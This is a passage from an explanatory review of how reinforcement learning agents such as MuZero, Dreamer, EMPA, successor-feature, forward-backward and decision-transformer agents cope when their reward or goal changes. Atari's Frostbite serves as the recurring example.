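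The agents had to move a jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners of the screen. Both learned to reach for the better target in the first stage, but neither adapted in the second, although Wan and colleagues tried a range of settings for each. Emptying the agents' memories at the change didn't solve the problem. Agents that kept their old memories also did poorly in the third stage, when they could practice everywhere. DreamerV2 kept reaching for the worse target even when the third stage was much longer.

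### How the old reward persists

To find the causes, Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners that had learned the first task about equally well on a grid. Only the first, which updated the values of randomly chosen squares, adapted. The second updated only the value of the square the agent was on. During the second stage the agent was always near T1, so squares farther away kept their old values, which directed it to T1.

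MuZero has a similar weakness. Its search ends in a learned estimate of future reward, and training pulls that estimate toward values the program calculated and stored when it visited each situation. While the agent is confined to the area around T1, the stored values for everywhere else stay the same. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains why MuZero adapted poorly.

The third planner used a model that predicts two steps ahead from only the current situation and the first action. Its predictions therefore reflect the second action that the old policy would take. In the game with two decisions, the model would still predict 10 points for "jump", as the old action values did.

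The two failed planners scored lower than Sarsa in the second stage. Sarsa still went to T1 and collected 1 point. The planners had partly adjusted to the lower reward at T1 but had not learned that T2 was better, so they mostly moved back and forth and scored nothing.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions also depend on its old policy. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and never changed the reward. The more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the training data, the less accurately the model predicted the rewards that policy would earn. This matters less in normal play because MuZero's search favors actions its policy network already prefers, and the model is more accurate for those. If the reward were reversed, the same preference would probably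 steer the search toward moves that now lose points.

MuZero's training also makes this worse, because the program learns to predict rewards, values and its own choices, but is not required to predict the next screen. Its model could therefore leave out anything that didn't affect the old score.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a different problem, which comes from using neural networks. If the agent keeps its old training examples, it continues to train on ones in which T1's reward is 4. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 then estimated T1's reward at about 2.5 when it was really 1, so T1 still looked better than T2, whose reward was 2. If the agent discards its old examples, it learns T1's new reward correctly but forgets T2's, because a network that trains on only one area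 loses what it learned about the others.

Wan and colleagues tested this explanation by building a planner for Mountain Car that replaced neural networks with a simpler method, in which learning about one situation affects only a few similar ones. This planner adapted almost perfectly, while a version with neural networks failed even with its best settings.

### Forgetting the right memories

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the memory problem by changing which examples the agent forgets. An ordinary replay memory discards its oldest examples when it is full, whereas theirs discards the oldest example near the new one. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old memories of T1 but not those of T2. To judge which examples are nearby, the agent first moves around at random and trains a small network to give similar codes to situations one action apart.

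They first tried this with deep Dyna-Q, a simple agent that trains on its model's predictions. It adapted in Mountain Car and on a small grid that it received as an image. It needed to store far fewer examples, about 30,000 in Mountain Car compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary version. On the small grid, two agents with very large ordinary memories came close to the best score while most examples of T1 were new and some of T2 remained. Their scores fell again as the examples of T2 disappeared.

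PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed the test with the new memory, and DreamerV2's estimate for T1 dropped to about 1. So these agents could plan well enough for this task once their models were accurate. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that the tasks were easy to explore and that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Longer tasks might also require a better planner, and Frostbite is surely a longer task, since building one igloo takes many jumps.

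Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided up the model as well as the memory. Their agent groups situations by the reward they bring, which in this test gives one group for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. Each group has its own part of the network to predict its reward. When a reward in one group doesn't fit what the agent has seen before, the agent deletes that group's memories, retrains that group's part of the network and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

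Deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer all adapted with this design, much faster than with selective forgetting alone. The advantage held in two harder versions of the test, one with random variation in the rewards and one in which the area around T1 also became slippery. Keeping three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time, but splitting only the part that predicts rewards added almost no memory or computing time.

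These repairs work better for a change in one place than for a change of goal. When every reward in Frostbite flips, selective forgetting corrects only the situations that the agent revisits, and its other memories still contain the old rewards. Sorting by reward would help more, because white floes on the same level all give the same reward, so one unexpected reward could correct the prediction for all of them.

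Old memories can also slow an agent down when its surroundings change but its goal doesn't. Kauvar and colleagues let a curiosity-driven version of Dreamer explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then added a ball. The agent took ten times as long to touch the ball as it did when the ball was there from the start. Animals do the opposite and investigate a new object sooner. When the agent replayed new and poorly predicted experiences more often, its performance on this test improved more than sixfold.

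### Giving a planner the new reward

The 2026 review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* concludes from the test that learning a model and searching with it don't guarantee that an agent can revise what is outdated and keep what is still valid. It also calls the test narrow.

Giving the agent the new reward function wouldn't always be enough, because an agent like Dreamer can't use the function directly. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, explain that Dreamer represents each situation as a set of numbers with no readable meaning, and learns to predict reward from those numbers. A person can't write "minus ten for each white floe" in terms of them. Someone has to replace the old rewards in the stored experience with new ones and train a new reward predictor, although the agent needn't play the game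 again.

Tamassia and colleagues added a layer of named properties to DreamerV3, such as the player's coordinates, and made the predicted reward depend only on those properties. A user can swap in any reward function that refers to the same properties. The agent then either searches for good actions without further learning or trains a new policy on experience simulated by its learned model. In their experiments, this agent handled new tasks better than purely neural models.

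The user has to choose the properties in advance, however, and the network usually needs labeled examples to learn them. If the network gets a property wrong, the agent receives the new rewards in the wrong situations. In Frostbite, if the user left the temperature off the list, the agent could not be given the goal of finishing each level at the last moment.

A correct reward function doesn't help if the model's other predictions are unreliable. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of skilled behavior and then used them to plan for different goals in the same environments. In one case the recordings showed an agent pushing a block into position, and the new goal was to move around while avoiding the block. The new goal was nearly the reverse of the old one and required only simple movement, but the model did badly.

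The reason is that the agent in the recordings always moved toward the block when it was far away, so a model could predict what came next from the position alone, with little use of the action. Nam and colleagues found that the model's predictions did respond less to the action when the agent was far from the block. A planner can't learn from such a model what would happen if the agent moved away.

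Nam and colleagues tested five image-based models on eight new tasks in four environments. The positions and actions in the new tasks were each familiar from training, and only their combinations were rare. All the kinds of model showed failures, though the severity varied by task and model. Models that received the exact positions of objects instead of images also got worse, so the problem was not only in recognizing what was on the screen.

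This finding complicates the diagnosis by Wan and colleagues, who treated a model of single steps as independent of the agent's policy. That is true of a complete table of what each action does, but a neural network trained on only one way of behaving can still depend on that behavior. For example, a Frostbite model trained only on high-scoring games would have little data on Bailey standing idle on the shore, the easiest way to get the lowest score.

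Li, Feng and colleagues had much more success in *Grounded World Model* (2026) with training data that wasn't collected for any particular task. Their model learns from videos paired with actions. To plan, it predicts the outcome of each candidate action, compares that outcome with a written description of the goal and picks the action whose outcome matches best. In simulation, it solved 87% of 288 tasks with instructions and visual signals it had not seen in training. Ten networks that turn images and instructions directly into actions averaged 22%, even after extra training. In a more realistic simulation, Li and colleagues' planner completed all 70 trials across 14 tasks, while π0.5, a leading network of the direct kind, completed 37.

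This is good evidence that planning with a learned model can give an agent flexible goals. The planner scores each imagined outcome afresh, so it has no values left over from an earlier goal. The varied training data probably helped too, but the experiments differ from those in *AnyGoal* in too many ways to show how much. Matching an outcome to a description also works better for a goal such as putting an object somewhere than for one such as touching every floe exactly once, which depends on the whole history of play.

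Other recent work concerns changes in how the world behaves. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent built on DreamerV3 needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change in how a small physical car handled. The paper leaves changed rewards to future research.

### EMPA and explicit rules

EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), a program that learned new games about as efficiently as people, is much closer to what Lake and colleagues had called for. Tenenbaum and Gershman helped build it. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* calls the approach theory-based reinforcement learning because EMPA learns a game as a set of explicit rules about objects.

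EMPA's rules cover how each kind of object moves, such as at random or in pursuit of another object; what happens when two kinds of object touch, such as one destroying or pushing the other; and when the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find rules that fit, scoring them by how well they predict what it has observed.

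To narrow down the rules, EMPA brings together kinds of object that it hasn't yet observed touching. It may plan a long route just to find out what an object does. Once it has a likely set of rules, it uses them to simulate possible futures and searches for a sequence of actions that wins. If the goal is to collect all the diamonds, the planner also gives credit for each diamond and for getting closer to the next one. When something important doesn't happen as predicted, EMPA plans again.

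The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games. Each person played six games, and 20 people played each game. All objects appeared as plain colored blocks, so players couldn't guess that a key opens a door. The researchers measured learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels that a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step.

EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. In a game based on Zelda, where the player fetches a key while avoiding fast-moving creatures, people and EMPA could finish within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four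 levels and had not reached the fifth after a million.

EMPA started with a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and the researchers told it which object it controlled and which were walls. It looked for rules in a restricted version of the language the games were written in. For example, it assumed that objects affect each other only by touching, and that a game ends when no objects of some kind are left. The comparison therefore shows how fast an agent can learn with suitable assumptions. The researchers leave open how well the approach would work where those assumptions fit less well.

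The researchers never changed EMPA's goal after it had learned a game. Some of the 90 games were variants with a different way to win, such as a version of Space Invaders in which the player had to destroy the base that normally gives protection. But the comparison treated each variant as a separate game to learn, and no person played two variants of the same game. The researchers write that EMPA "could be extended" to play like a child who tries to lose as quickly as possible, or who touches each type of object exactly once to show somebody how the game works. EMPA's flexibility with goals therefore follows from its design, but the study didn't measure it.

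EMPA's design makes some new goals look easy. It learns which objects are deadly after touching them a few times, and it could use that knowledge to lose on purpose. It would also know about objects that don't matter for winning, because it tests what everything does. People explore less and tend to stick with the first way of winning they find. Stopping just short of 300 points would take more work, because the planner's goals all concern contact between objects or the number of objects left.

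*One Life to Learn* (2025) comes closer to a measurement for models made of explicit rules. The researchers wrote a new reward function and two plans, one better than the other, for each of three scenarios. Simulating both plans in the learned model identified the better one every time. But ranking two finished plans is much easier than finding a good one, and three scenarios are very few.

EMPA depended on its planner as well as the rules it learned. When the researchers removed parts of the planner and left the rule learning in place, EMPA failed to win many games, and in the worst cases it failed about as often as double DQN. Lake and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete. An agent can keep its model of the game when the goal changes, but it must also use the model to recalculate which actions are worth taking, and that may be the harder part in a game as long as Frostbite.

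## Predictions that can be rescored for a new reward

A planner has to recalculate which actions are worth taking every time the goal changes. An agent can instead do most of this work in advance by learning what each action is likely to lead to and storing those predictions separately from any reward. When it gets a new goal, it multiplies the predictions by new weights, which takes almost no time. But this works well only if the agent has stored predictions for a way of playing that suits the new goal.

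### Separating events from what they are worth

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward as a sum of features times weights:

R(s, a, s′) = φ₁ × w₁ + φ₂ × w₂ + … = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features φ describe what happens when action a takes the player from situation s to s′, and the weights w say how much each of those things is worth. In Frostbite, one feature could be 1 whenever Bailey lands on a white floe, and another could be 1 whenever Bailey catches a fish. For a given policy, the agent learns the expected total of each feature, with later events counting for a little less:

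ψ(s, a) = E[ φ at the first step + γ × φ at the second + γ² × φ at the third + … ]

These totals are the policy's successor features. Multiplying them by the weights gives the policy's action values:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose a player can expect 12 more white floes and 1 fish after jumping left, and 8 floes and 3 fish after jumping right. If only floes count, at 10 points each, left is worth 120 and right is worth 80. If only fish count, at 1 point each, left is worth 1 and right is worth 3. The player can switch from left to right without practice, because the predictions stay the same and only the points for each item change.

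Peter Dayan introduced the basic idea in 1993 with the successor representation, which predicts how often a policy will visit each situation. It suits problems with few enough situations to list. Barreto and colleagues extended it to features, which a neural network can learn to predict. The training resembles DQN's, with the features in place of the reward. The target is the features just observed plus γ times the prediction for the next situation.

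### One stored policy, then two

The earlier game with two decisions shows the weakness of this method. In that game, "wait" scores 2 and "jump" leads to a choice at B between x for 10 and y for 0. Let points be the only feature, with a weight of 1 for the normal goal and −1 for the reversed one. The old policy jumps and then chooses x, so the predicted score for "jump" is 10. With the weight at −1, "jump" is worth −10 and "wait" is worth −2. The agent therefore waits and scores 2, although it could have scored 0 by jumping and choosing y. A DQN that picks its lowest-valued action makes the same mistake for the same reason.

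Now suppose the agent has also stored the successor features of a second policy, one that chooses y in B.

| Situation and action | Points predicted under the old policy | Points predicted under the second policy | Better of the two values at weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| A, jump | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, x | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| B, y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent jumps, chooses y and scores 0. Barreto and colleagues call this procedure generalized policy improvement. In each situation, the agent uses the new weights to calculate the value of every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are exact, the result is at least as good as the best stored policy. It can be better than all of them because the agent may follow one policy in one situation and another in the next. People seemed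 to do something similar with their old favorite cities in the gem experiments.

However, the agent must first learn the second policy. If points are the only feature, every goal is to get either more points or fewer, so an agent that has trained for a policy that chooses y has already practiced the reversed goal. With more features, the agent could happen to have a suitable policy from training for another goal, such as reaching an object found only at y.

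Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best policy for the new goal:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest trained weights + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest size the features can have, and ε is the error in the stored values. The limit is small if the agent has trained for a similar goal. It is useless for a reversed reward if the agent has trained only for the original. The distance from w to −w is twice the length of w, which makes the limit 4 × φ_max × (length of w) / (1 − γ). The best and worst possible totals never differ by more than half of that, so any policy would satisfy the limit.

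In one of their experiments, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up or avoiding three kinds of object on its way to a target. The rewards for the three kinds changed to random values between −1 and 1 every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. All three rewards should switch sign in about one change out of eight. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much per task as agents using an older method that reuses policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning agents. The agents kept learning during each task, so these averages combine immediate adaptation with relearning.

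In a second experiment, the agent came closer to switching goals immediately. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and its performance on the other 8 also improved. But they had chosen the arm's distance from each of the 12 targets as the features, so the agent already had a feature for every goal in the test.

Storing separate predictions for each policy becomes impractical when there are many policies. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018) therefore uses a single network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input, and tests it on new tasks in a three-dimensional environment.

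### Successor features on Atari

Someone still has to choose the features, which would be a lot of work for 57 different Atari games. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent, VISR, that learns its own features while playing without seeing any rewards. VISR repeatedly picks five random weights and plays in a way that depends on them, while another part of the network learns to predict those weights from the screen. The agent learns to make the weights easy to predict, so it develops behaviors that look different from one another, and the features come to describe things on the screen that the player can influence.

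VISR trained this way for 250 million steps on each game. It then got 100,000 steps with the game's rewards, which is about two hours of play at the usual four frames per step. It used linear regression on these steps to find the weights that best matched the rewards, without adjusting its network.

VISR's mean score was 109 on a scale where random play is 0 and a human professional is 100, and it reached human level on 12 games. Its median was only 9, so a few very high scores account for most of the mean. A DQN trained with rewards for 10 million steps had about the same median but a mean of 28. Some of VISR's success may come from staying alive, because it could detect when a game ended. An agent whose only reward was a small constant amount for each step it survived had a mean of 41 and reached human level on 8 games.

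Hansen, Dabney and colleagues tested VISR only on the normal scores, but its design should suit a reversed reward. If every reward changes sign, the regression gives the same weights with their signs flipped, and VISR was as likely to train with those weights as with the originals. This could be tested on Frostbite with little effort, preferably with the goal of surviving while scoring few points.

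### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, took this idea further with a method that learns its features and its predictions together. It describes each goal by a list of numbers, the task vector z, and trains two networks. The forward network F takes a situation, an action and a task vector, and summarizes where the player will go from there when pursuing that goal. The backward network B summarizes the ways of reaching a situation. Multiplying their outputs gives a prediction of how much time the player will spend in any later situation s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data:

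predicted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

When someone supplies a reward function, the agent computes the task vector from it and then acts:

z = average of r(s) × B(s) over the training data

chosen action = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

If the predictions are exact, this action is the best one. An action's value is the sum of the predicted visits to each situation times the reward there, which equals F(s, a, z) · z. The agent always picks the action with the highest value, and those values are correct for an agent that keeps doing so. No other policy can do better than one that meets both conditions.

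Because z is an average of rewards, reversing every reward turns z into −z. F takes z as an input, so its predictions depend on the goal and do not just change sign. In the game with two decisions, suppose B gives each of the three endings (wait, x and y) its own position in the list. Up to a constant factor, the normal goal is then z = (2, 10, 0) and the reversed goal is (−2, −10, 0). For the normal goal, F predicts that "jump" leads to x, or (0, 1, 0), so jumping is worth 10. For the reversed goal, F predicts that "jump" leads to y, or (0, 0, 1), so jumping is worth 0. Waiting is then worth −2, so the agent jumps and chooses y.

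The method gets this right because its training included the reversed goal. Each training step picks a task vector at random and improves the predictions for that goal, using recorded experience without rewards. The agent therefore trains for −z as much as for z. It doesn't have to pursue each goal in the game, because one recorded move can improve the predictions for any number of goals.

An exact solution can require as many numbers in z as there are combinations of situation and action, which is infeasible for Frostbite. With fewer numbers, the method loses detail. In a small maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal, and that using 75 captured more detail.

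Touati and Ollivier also tried the method on an Atari game, Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent saw the screen and had to reach whichever of 148 positions it was given without being caught by a monster. With enough numbers in z, it did as well as a DQN trained specifically to reach positions. It could also take on goals that the DQN couldn't, such as reaching one position while avoiding others, which they specified by subtracting the forbidden positions from the task vector. They show example routes for these goals but don't report success rates. B received only the player's coordinates, so the agent could only pursue goals that depended on the player's position.

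### Walking forwards and backwards with the same network

Researchers call this kind of adaptation zero-shot reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as adaptation without practice, planning or substantial computation.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested agents on 13 tasks involving simulated bodies and a maze. The agents first learned from reward-free recordings made by three exploration programs. For most tasks, they then received 10,000 example situations with their rewards and had to perform immediately. On average, the forward-backward method achieved 81% of the score of a standard learning algorithm trained separately for each task on the same recordings.

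Four of the tasks required a simulated cheetah to move in opposite directions. These are the forward-backward method's average scores, where 1,000 is the maximum:

| Program that made the recordings | Walk forwards | Walk backwards | Run forwards | Run backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 844 | 981 | 267 | 238 |
| Proto | 908 | 742 | 210 | 157 |
| RND | 827 | 793 | 247 | 185 |

In each row, the same trained network handled all four tasks. The cheetah walked well but ran poorly in both directions, perhaps because the recordings contained little fast running. The backward tasks are harder than exact reversals of the forward tasks, since an agent that only had to avoid moving forwards could stand still. By contrast, the cheetah in *Reward Inflation* needed lengthy retraining to run backwards.

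The agent can also return to the first goal without having forgotten anything, because changing the goal doesn't change the network's weights. Rainbow, in contrast, forgot earlier games as it rotated through them.

This is evidence against Lake and colleagues' second conjecture, that switching goals so easily requires planning with a model. The cheetah takes on a new goal with a little arithmetic. The method never simulates a sequence of events, and it learns what to do for different goals during training, before anyone specifies one. One could still argue that the two networks together amount to a model, and Touati and colleagues place the method between model-free and model-based learning. The tasks are also much simpler than Frostbite, and the networks received exact positions and speeds instead of images.

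The same experiments show how much successor features depend on the choice of features. One set of features came from a network trained to identify which action led from one situation to the next. These features beat the forward-backward method on all four cheetah tasks with two of the three sets of recordings. In the maze, they scored between 4 and 8, while the forward-backward method scored between 326 and 710. A maze agent whose features are just its two coordinates also fails, because a weighted sum of them can express "go as far right as possible" but not "go to this spot in the middle".

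### Behavior that the data must contain

Like planners with learned models, these agents depend on varied data. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that their methods won't work for tasks too different from the recorded behavior.

The problem can arise even when the agent collects its own data. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with the forward-backward method. When the robot explored by pursuing random goals, its experience became less varied over time and its performance on new tasks got worse. It also dragged its feet. A penalty for unnatural movement fixed the dragging but further reduced the variety of its experience, probably because standing still was the safest way to avoid the penalty.

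Hu and colleagues then had the robot aim for situations it had rarely reached. In simulation, it did better on new tasks this way than with other ways of exploring, and the learned behaviors worked on a physical robot without further training. An earlier project, BFM-Zero, had used such a method on a humanoid robot with the help of recorded human movements. So the approach works for walking on real hardware, but getting useful variety took deliberate effort.

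Missing data can also make an agent overconfident. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) examined forward-backward networks on two walking tasks. The networks' predictions should be positive, since they describe visits to situations, but many were negative and some were enormous. Zheng and colleagues blame this partly on the networks' limited ability to represent complicated behavior, and partly on training that relies on estimates for actions absent from the data. Such actions can be rated too highly because no recorded result contradicts the estimate. Their version stays close to recorded actions and uses a different kind of network, and it matched or nearly matched the best results in their tests. Staying close to the data makes the agent more reliable, but presumably less suited to goals that call for unusual behavior.

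Choosing practice goals involves a similar compromise. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that most random task vectors reward things the agent can hardly influence, so practicing for them teaches it little. They instead chose goals that fit stretches of recorded behavior, which improved performance on new tasks by an average of 20%. However, the agent is then no longer guaranteed to practice for −z as often as for z. If the recordings contained no behavior resembling pursuit of the reversed goal, the agent would seldom practice for it.

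*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) simplifies the method in a way that matters more for reversals. Its forward network predicts only what follows if the player keeps behaving as in the data, and the agent uses these predictions to pick the best action. In the game with two decisions, suppose the recorded players chose x and y equally often, so that "jump" leads to 5 points on average. Under the normal reward, the agent correctly jumps, since 5 is more than 2. Under the reversed reward, "jump" is worth −5 and "wait" −2, so it waits. The simpler predictions are easier to learn, but they bring back the problem of having only one stored policy.

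### Telling the agent what the reward is

The agent also needs reward values for the new goal. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 examples for most tasks, but the agent may not have to play to get them. If someone can write the reward as a function, a computer can apply it to situations already in the data. If the goal were the lowest score in Frostbite, a program could go through stored frames and give −10 to each one in which Bailey lands on a white floe in level 1.

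This works less well when the events that matter are rare. If only a handful of the 10,000 frames show Bailey catching a fish, the estimate of the task vector will depend heavily on what else was in those few frames. Adding more frames would help, or someone could pick out frames with fish and correct for that selection. A person told to catch fish needs no examples, but does need to understand the instruction. These agents can't turn an instruction into rewards, so a human or another program has to do it.

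### Goals that don't add up

All of these methods value a policy by adding up rewards over time. This works for the Frostbite goals that only change the weights or signs of events, but not for a goal such as getting exactly 300 points. If points are the feature, a positive weight favors the highest possible score and a negative weight the lowest, so no weight makes the agent stop at 300.

A reward based on the on-screen score can get around this. For example, the agent could receive more reward at the end of the game the closer its final score is to 300. But its features would then have to distinguish 290 points from 300 as well as track the floes and the igloo. An agent that has trouble telling neighboring situations apart, like the one that stopped next to its goal in the maze, might well finish on 290.

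*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to many goals that aren't sums of rewards. A goal can be any smooth function of how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. For example, the goal might be to try everything equally often. In a game with one situation and two buttons, the best policy for that goal presses each button half the time. The standard forward-backward method may store only policies that always press the same button, because for any ordinary reward one of those earns as much as any other policy.

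Bagatella and colleagues therefore reward the agent during training for being unpredictable, so that it also stores policies that act partly at random. The length of the task vector controls how random they are, from completely random at length zero to nearly fixed choices close to the maximum length. When the agent receives a goal, it searches through task vectors, predicts how often each policy would visit each situation, and keeps the policy that scores best for that goal. With perfect training, some stored policy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result, though the search may not find it. In small test environments, the method solved several problems that the standard version couldn't.

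The method would only partly solve the 300-point problem because it evaluates a policy by its average behavior. It could be used to target an average of 300 points, but a policy that scored 0 in half its games and 600 in the other half would meet that goal without ever scoring 300.

The search also takes more computation than a single multiplication. Di Ventura and colleagues note that this computation grows with the number of stored policies, and they leave open how much an agent can search before its adaptation no longer counts as zero-shot.

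A more direct option is to try stored behaviors in the game and keep those that work. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, did this to collect many different good solutions to each of 18 simulated tasks. Searching through task vectors worked far better than changing a network's connections at random, especially when rewards were rare. The same approach could handle the goal of "exactly 300 points", because it needs only a score for each finished game. However, each search used 200,000 trial runs, or 100 to 200 million steps. Finding a single solution would take fewer, but the agent would still be practicing for the new goal, which Lake and colleagues' human player supposedly doesn't need to do.

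## Networks that take the goal as an input

A DQN has no input that specifies the goal, but researchers can add one and train a single network on many goals. The network can then take on a new goal at once, but usually only if the goal, or the change of goal, resembles ones it has practiced. In the most direct test of Lake and colleagues' example, a network that had learned to win a card game and to lose four other games switched to losing the card game without practicing that.

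### One network for many goals

An ordinary value network estimates V(s), the total future reward from situation s. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained networks to estimate V(s, g), where g is a description of the goal. The reward then depends on the goal too, and *Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation* (2023) writes it as R(s′, g). Adding g to the target that DQN computes after each move gives:

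target = R(s′, g) + γ × (highest value of Q(s′, a′, g))

Both parts of the target now refer to the same goal. In the earlier two-decision game, a fully trained network would therefore assign "jump" a value of 10 when g means "score high" and 0 when g means "score low".

Schaul and colleagues also wanted the network to handle goals it had not practiced. They found a short list of numbers for each situation and each goal, so that combining a situation's list with a goal's list gave the observed value. They then trained the network to produce these lists from the situation and the goal. The network can also produce a list for a goal it has not seen, and they found that it could generalize to such goals.

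The extra input is useless if the goal never varies during training. Training a network to play Frostbite only with the input "high score" does not teach it what to do when the input is "low score".

### Learning from failed attempts

Training on many goals could take many times as long as training on one. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a way to reduce this cost, called hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts as successes at something else. In Frostbite it could work like this:

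1. The program asks for the fourth row of ice floes, and the network steers Bailey toward it.
2. Bailey reaches the second row and drowns. The attempt earns no reward, and the program stores it.
3. The program makes a copy of the attempt, changes the goal in the copy to "reach the second row" and recalculates the reward, which is now 1.
4. The network trains on both versions. The copy teaches it how to reach the second row.

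The copy is valid because the floes and the water behave the same way whatever Bailey is trying to do. The program can use a state reached later in the same attempt as the new goal, or pick a goal at random. If there are only a few possible goals, it can train on all of them at once. It must be able to work out the reward for any goal from the stored record.

The same idea could fix part of DQN's problem with old rewards in its replay memory. If the program were told the reward had reversed, it could flip the sign of every stored reward. The network would still have to retrain, and most of the memories would be of high-scoring play.

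### Asking for a score

Some of the Frostbite goals are target scores, such as getting as close as possible to 100 or 300 points without going over. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow similar commands, each to earn a certain total reward within a certain time. The agent learns to copy what players did when they got the requested result, rather than predicting rewards or searching for the best policy.

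*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) describes the procedure. The program picks a random moment in a recorded game, adds up the rewards from then until the end, and counts the remaining steps. It then trains the network to output the action the player took, given the situation and those two numbers. During play, the user supplies the two numbers. After each move, the program reduces the reward total by the reward just received and the step count by one.

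In the game with two decisions, the recorded players who scored 10 jumped and chose x, those who scored 2 waited, and those who scored 0 jumped and chose y. A network asked for 0 points therefore jumps and chooses y, which is the best play under a reversed reward. It does this without planning and without anyone reversing the reward. But if no recorded player chose y, the network has no example to copy.

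The time command is useful in Frostbite because it distinguishes goals that call for similar scores. Asking for no points in very little time amounts to asking for a quick death, and asking for few points over a long time is close to asking the agent to survive with a low score. The score and time commands can't be used to specify a preference for fish.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their network receives the last 30 steps of play (50 in Pong), each with the screen, the action and the number of points still to get. For each of four Atari games, they trained it on 500,000 steps from the record of a DQN learning that game. This record is good material for learning to meet requests for low scores, since it includes games the DQN played as a beginner.

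If a decision transformer were given a target of 100 points in Frostbite, the remaining target would fall by 10 with each white floe it landed on in level 1. After ten floes the target would be zero, and the network should then do what recorded players did when they scored no more points, such as fall into the water. Someone could also have it try to beat a friend narrowly by setting the target to the friend's score plus ten.

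### How closely the scores match the requests

Chen and colleagues varied the requested score over a wide range and found that it was highly correlated with the achieved score on every task. In Pong and two simulated movement tasks, the two matched almost perfectly. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a network that always achieved twice the requested score would have a perfect correlation and still fail at the goal "closest to 100".

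Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured the size of the errors. They left out the top and bottom 5% of scores in the training data and requested seven evenly spaced scores within the remaining range. On the scale below, 0 is the lowest request and 100 the highest.

| Game | Average error of the decision transformer | Average error of Tanaka and colleagues' version |
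|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 | 21.0 |

A player who ignored the requests and always scored 50 would have an average error of about 29. The standard decision transformer did only somewhat better in Breakout and Pong, and it did worse in the other two games. Its error in Qbert was more than 100, which falling short could hardly produce, so it must often have scored far above the highest request. But the Qbert figure is very uncertain because results differed enormously among the three trained copies.

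This problem is clearest when the requested reward is low. Tanaka and colleagues tracked how much of the requested reward remained as a simulated ant earned rewards by moving. With the standard network, this amount fell at a nearly constant rate and ended far below zero for every request, including the lowest, because the ant kept collecting rewards after reaching its target. A Frostbite player that behaved this way with a target of 100 points would pass it and keep building the igloo, much as a DQN would.

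The cause seems to be how the transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among its inputs. In the ant task, most of it went to the situations and very little to the requested total. Tanaka and colleagues gave the request its own path through the network so that it would always affect the output. This cut the error in the ant task from 23.2 to 3.5. It also roughly halved the error in three of the Atari games and reduced it by more than three quarters in Qbert.

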